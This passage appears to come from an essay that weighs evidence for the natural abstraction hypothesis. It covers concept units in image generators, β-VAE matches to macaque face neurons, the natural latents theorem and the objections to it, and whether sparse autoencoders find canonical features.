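3. Concepts like "tree" are therefore natural summaries of the world, which a wide range of learners will discover, and not just a human habit.

The conclusion is a version of what Wentworth calls the natural abstraction hypothesis. An abstraction here is a small summary of a complicated thing that keeps only what matters for predicting other things. A spinning gear's speed is a good summary because it affects everything the gear touches, while the jiggling of one atom in the gear has no effect that anyone could predict. According to the hypothesis, the world has many such summaries, and people, animals and neural networks will mostly settle on the same ones. Wentworth was interested in this because it would be easier to make an AI system safe if it already had a simple internal version of the things people care about.

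### Searching for what people already have words for

Nearly every search for a named control began with a list of names, such as object classes or CelebA's attributes. These searches found many human concepts in generators, but they don't show how much of a generator consists of human concepts. Wu and colleagues' table lists 33 style channels, about half a percent of the 6,048 that scale units. The table would be the same even if the other 99.5% controlled patterns that nobody has a word for.

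Searches that don't start from a list of classes are a better test. When people described a living-room generator's units in their own words, they tended to agree on about two fifths of them, which no list of classes can explain. But the rest had no agreed name, and people who have to describe something in a word or two tend to choose the nearest familiar noun.

Wentworth's argument requires only that human concepts have simple internal versions, not that most units match human concepts. The tree control supports this even though it uses 20 units rather than one, because it takes few bits to specify. Picking out the 20 units that draw trees from 512 takes about 118 bits, roughly as many as 15 typed characters, while specifying an arbitrary direction across all 512 would take thousands. The control is incomplete, though, since many tree pixels remained with the 20 units off.

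### A control for glasses and a concept of glasses

A person who has the concept of glasses can recognise them on a face, folded on a table or in a cartoon, and knows that they help people see. StyleGAN2's generator can't recognise glasses, because it doesn't take photographs as input. It can only draw them, and little in its training pictures would have taught it to draw them anywhere except on a face.

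The glasses channels show that the generator can vary glasses separately from much of the rest of a portrait. This is an achievement for a network trained without labels, and it is part of what a concept lets people do, since they can imagine the same face with and without glasses. The controls also generalize to some extent. Several still worked after the generator was fine-tuned on cartoons and paintings, but the smile channel was partly tied to a particular position in the picture.

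Sparse features come closer to doing both jobs, though a feature that locates horses well may be poor at removing them.

Whether these networks have concepts depends on the definition of a concept. Some units and features qualify, at least roughly, if a concept is just an internal variable that tracks a property and can produce it. A stricter definition could also require knowing what glasses are for, which the experiments on generators don't test.

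### What agreement between networks shows

The finding that different networks have units for the same things is harder to dismiss as a product of the search, because *Rosetta Neurons* found shared concepts without a list of concept names. But the networks already had a great deal in common.

The networks learned from photographs that people chose to take, usually with the subject near the middle. People also chose the categories, such as bedrooms and churches, and software cropped the portraits around the face. The concepts a network learns from such a collection will therefore partly reflect what people choose to photograph. For example, the shared concepts for tench, a fish, included parts of the person holding it, because anglers' photographs often show someone holding the catch.

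Most of the networks were also convolutional, which favours patterns that can appear anywhere in a picture. Convolutional classifiers often rely on texture where people would rely on shape, so two of them can learn similar concepts that differ from ours. Diffusion transformers have a different design, but text-to-image models learn from captions. A feature for "dress" is much less surprising in a network trained on many captions containing that word. The GANs trained without labels are better evidence on this point, even though they are older and weaker generators.

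If two training runs produce the same control, that rules out the possibility that the control is a fluke of the random starting weights. But to show that the world itself makes certain concepts more likely to be learned, one would want to find the same concepts in a learner with different experience and a different design.

### Single neurons in macaques

*Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons* (Higgins, Chang and colleagues, 2021) compared the variables of a β-VAE with recordings from 159 face-selective neurons in two macaques. The monkeys had looked at 2,100 photographs of human faces, each for 150 milliseconds at a time. The β-VAE learned without labels from mirror images of the same photographs.

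With x as a face and z as the code from which the network rebuilds it, here up to 50 numbers, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid x)}[\log p(x\mid z)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The first term rewards accurate copies, and the second penalises codes that deviate from a set of independent normal variables. A higher β usually gives fewer and more separate variables but blurrier faces.

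To compare the two systems, Higgins and colleagues predicted each neuron's firing rate from all the β-VAE's variables, using a form of regression that sets the weights of unhelpful variables to zero. They then computed DCI's completeness score from the weights, with neurons in place of attributes, so a neuron that depends on only one variable scores 1. The overall score counts neurons with larger total regression weights more heavily.

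The β-VAEs scored higher than every other model tested, including ordinary autoencoders, a face-recognition network and a hand-built model of face shape and appearance. They scored about as high as small groups of the monkeys' own neurons did when used to predict the full set. When Higgins and colleagues replaced the recordings with random mixtures of the neurons' responses, the scores fell sharply. Because the mixtures came from the same recordings, this drop indicates that the β-VAE's variables matched individual neurons, not just the information in the whole population. Bau's rotation test on AlexNet gave a similar result for artificial units.

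Across 400 β-VAEs (40 values of β, with ten random seeds each), those that scored higher on a measure of disentanglement also tended to match the neurons better, with a correlation of 0.96. Using one good β-VAE, Higgins and colleagues reconstructed recognisable versions of new faces from the activity of just 12 neurons.

The main comparison used 51 of the 400 models, chosen for high disentanglement. The choice didn't use the neural data, which is a strength. But the disentanglement measure scores a model by how well its variables match those of models trained with other seeds. The claim that good β-VAEs all learn much the same variables is therefore partly a result of how the good ones were chosen.

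People also agree less about what these variables control than labels such as "smile" and "gender" suggest. Higgins and colleagues showed 300 people the effects of 11 variables and offered 17 possible answers, including "none of the above". On average, 32% chose the most popular answer, compared with about 12% by chance. Agreement ranged from 11% to 71%. Some of the disagreement was between similar answers, such as eye size and eye distance, so the variables may be more meaningful than the average suggests. Even so, the results only modestly support calling them human concepts.

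The score also measures the form of the match, not how much it explains, so a neuron that no variable can predict doesn't lower it. A single β-VAE variable explained more than half as much as all 50 variables of the best hand-built model for only about 10% of the neurons. Higgins and colleagues say that their handful of variables can't describe every face, and attribute this to the small training set. *Disentangled deep generative models reveal coding principles*, a study of face processing in humans, notes a similar gap. The variables of its autoencoder didn't seem to capture details such as the relative position and size of the eyes or nose, which earlier work had found to be encoded in primate face patches.

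Finally, this experiment did not change the neurons' activity. A neuron that fires for smiling faces correlates with them, but its effect is untested, as with a unit whose map matches trees before anyone has switched it off. If women in the photographs tend to have longer hair, a neuron that responds to hair length would also correlate with a variable for gender.

Still, the macaques had learned to see long before anyone showed them these photographs, so shared training pictures can't explain the match as they might for two GANs. The remaining similarities are that monkeys are closely related to humans and that the basic layout of convolutional networks is based on the visual cortex.

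### Whether the world picks out the concepts

Even perfect agreement among learners would leave open why they agree. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give conditions under which two learners have no choice. Suppose that both make the same predictions about two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but may use different internal variables to do it. A variable Λ mediates between the parts if they are independent once Λ is known. A variable Λ′ is redundant if either part is enough to work it out:

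$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda), \qquad \Lambda' = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$$

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium can be determined from either of two well-separated chunks of the gas. Given the temperature, the molecules in one chunk are statistically independent of those in the other. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent.

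They prove that any mediating variable determines any redundant one. Everything the two parts share has to go through Λ, and both parts contain Λ′, so Λ must contain it too. The result survives small errors. If seeing one part leaves at most $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$ bits of uncertainty about Λ′, and the parts are still dependent by $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ bits given Λ, then

$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \le \epsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\,\epsilon_{\text{red}}$$

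If a portrait is cut down the middle, each half shows half of the smile and one lens of the glasses, so either half is nearly enough to tell whether the person is smiling or wearing glasses. Any network that fully accounts for how the halves fit together must therefore contain enough information to tell whether the person is smiling.

For StyleGAN2 this is true but unsurprising, because w already determines nearly the whole picture. The surprising discovery was that one style channel controls the smile, and the theorem doesn't cover that. Another network could spread the same information over thousands of variables and still satisfy the theorem.

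In 2023, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner objected to earlier versions of the theory on the grounds that two descriptions can contain the same information even when translating between them is computationally infeasible, as with a good cipher. Wentworth agreed that this was a gap and was already working on it. The 2025 theorem still concerns only information.

They also objected that redundancy depends on how one divides up the world. If two particles are always on the same side of a line, each one's position reveals something about the other's. But if the pair is described by their midpoint and the distance between them, the redundancy can vanish. Wentworth replied that physics provides a preferred way to divide the world into neighbouring patches of space and time. That excludes strange mixtures, but it doesn't settle every case. If a portrait is cut below the eyes instead of down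 the middle, the glasses all fall in the upper part, so the theorem no longer applies to them. A defender can answer that one suitable cut is enough, but then the theory must specify which cuts count, or too many things will qualify as natural.

On other points the two sides largely agreed. The early theorems dealt with infinite distances, whereas a gear's speed matters only over finite ones, such as across a room, but *Natural Latents* handles finite and approximate cases. Wentworth also accepted that some earlier claims about what the theorems had proved were too strong. Chan, Lang and Jenner pointed out that the evidence for the hypothesis came mostly from intuition and examples, and that no large experiments had tested it. The tree units are one of those examples, so citing the theory in support of them would be circular.

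### Whether there is one right set of features

Wentworth also hypothesizes that natural concepts don't shade into one another. Otherwise two learners could have slightly different versions of every concept, and there would be no fact about which one a word refers to. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) seemed to offer a test, because if a network has a definite list of concepts, SAEs of different sizes should recover the same list, or at least parts of it.

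Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tried this on two language models in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. For one layer of GPT-2 Small, they compared SAEs with between 768 and 98,304 features. Some features in the larger SAEs were missing from the smaller ones. For example, 657 of the 1,536 features in one SAE had no close counterpart in the SAE with 768.

That alone would be harmless, since a larger SAE has room for more features. But larger SAEs also merge concepts, which is a greater problem. Imagine pictures of circles, squares and triangles in red, green or blue. A small SAE can use six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, with two active per picture. A larger one can use nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square", with only one active per picture. The nine features contain no new information, but the sparsity penalty favours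 them because fewer are active at once.

To see how common this was, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the feature directions of an SAE with 49,152 features. It represented each direction as a sum of about four simpler ones. A feature for Albert Einstein split into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. The simpler directions explained 55% of the variance, so the splitting was far from complete.

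These were language models, but SAEs for image generators are also trained to use few features at a time. Finding a "red dress" feature in one of them therefore doesn't show that the generator treats red dresses as a unit, because the feature may depend on the dictionary size someone chose. All the GPT-2 dictionaries described the same layer, though, so the disagreement may come from the SAEs and not from the network. The result is also stronger evidence against a single correct level of detail than against natural concepts, since people have the concepts "blue", "square" and "blue square" at once without confusion.

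Units and style channels avoid this problem because the generator's design fixes them, but that doesn't explain why any of them should match a single concept. In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) prove that this must happen under certain conditions in networks that learn to classify inputs generated from hidden variables. When there are at least as many neurons as relevant variables, the best network recovers those variables, but generally only as mixtures. Each neuron must match one variable if, among other conditions, the numbers of neurons and variables are equal, the variables are sparse, neuron activity can't be negative, and training favours low activity.

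A small calculation shows why. Take two independent variables with exponential distributions and a mean of 1, so small values are common and large ones rare. A neuron that copies one of them has a variance of 1 and an average squared activity of 2. A neuron that adds the two, scaled to the same variance, has an average squared activity of 3. Subtracting one from the other would lower the average squared activity, but the result would sometimes be negative, and the neurons' activity cannot be negative. Copying therefore gives the lowest average squared activity allowed. In simulations with ten random seeds, neurons came to match single variables only when the data were sparse and the neurons could not go negative.

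Zhou and Klindt also prove that a sparse method can recover individual variables from a mixture if each input contains only a few of them and the mixture keeps different combinations distinguishable. This helps explain why SAEs work as well as they do. But the proof assumes that a true list of variables exists, and Leask and colleagues' example of colours and shapes shows how hard it can be to say whether that list has six entries or nine.

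StyleGAN2 doesn't meet the proof's conditions for one-to-one neurons. It learns without labels, its units can take negative values, and it has thousands of units for an unknown number of underlying variables. So the proof doesn't explain the smile channel, though it makes single-concept units less mysterious in general.
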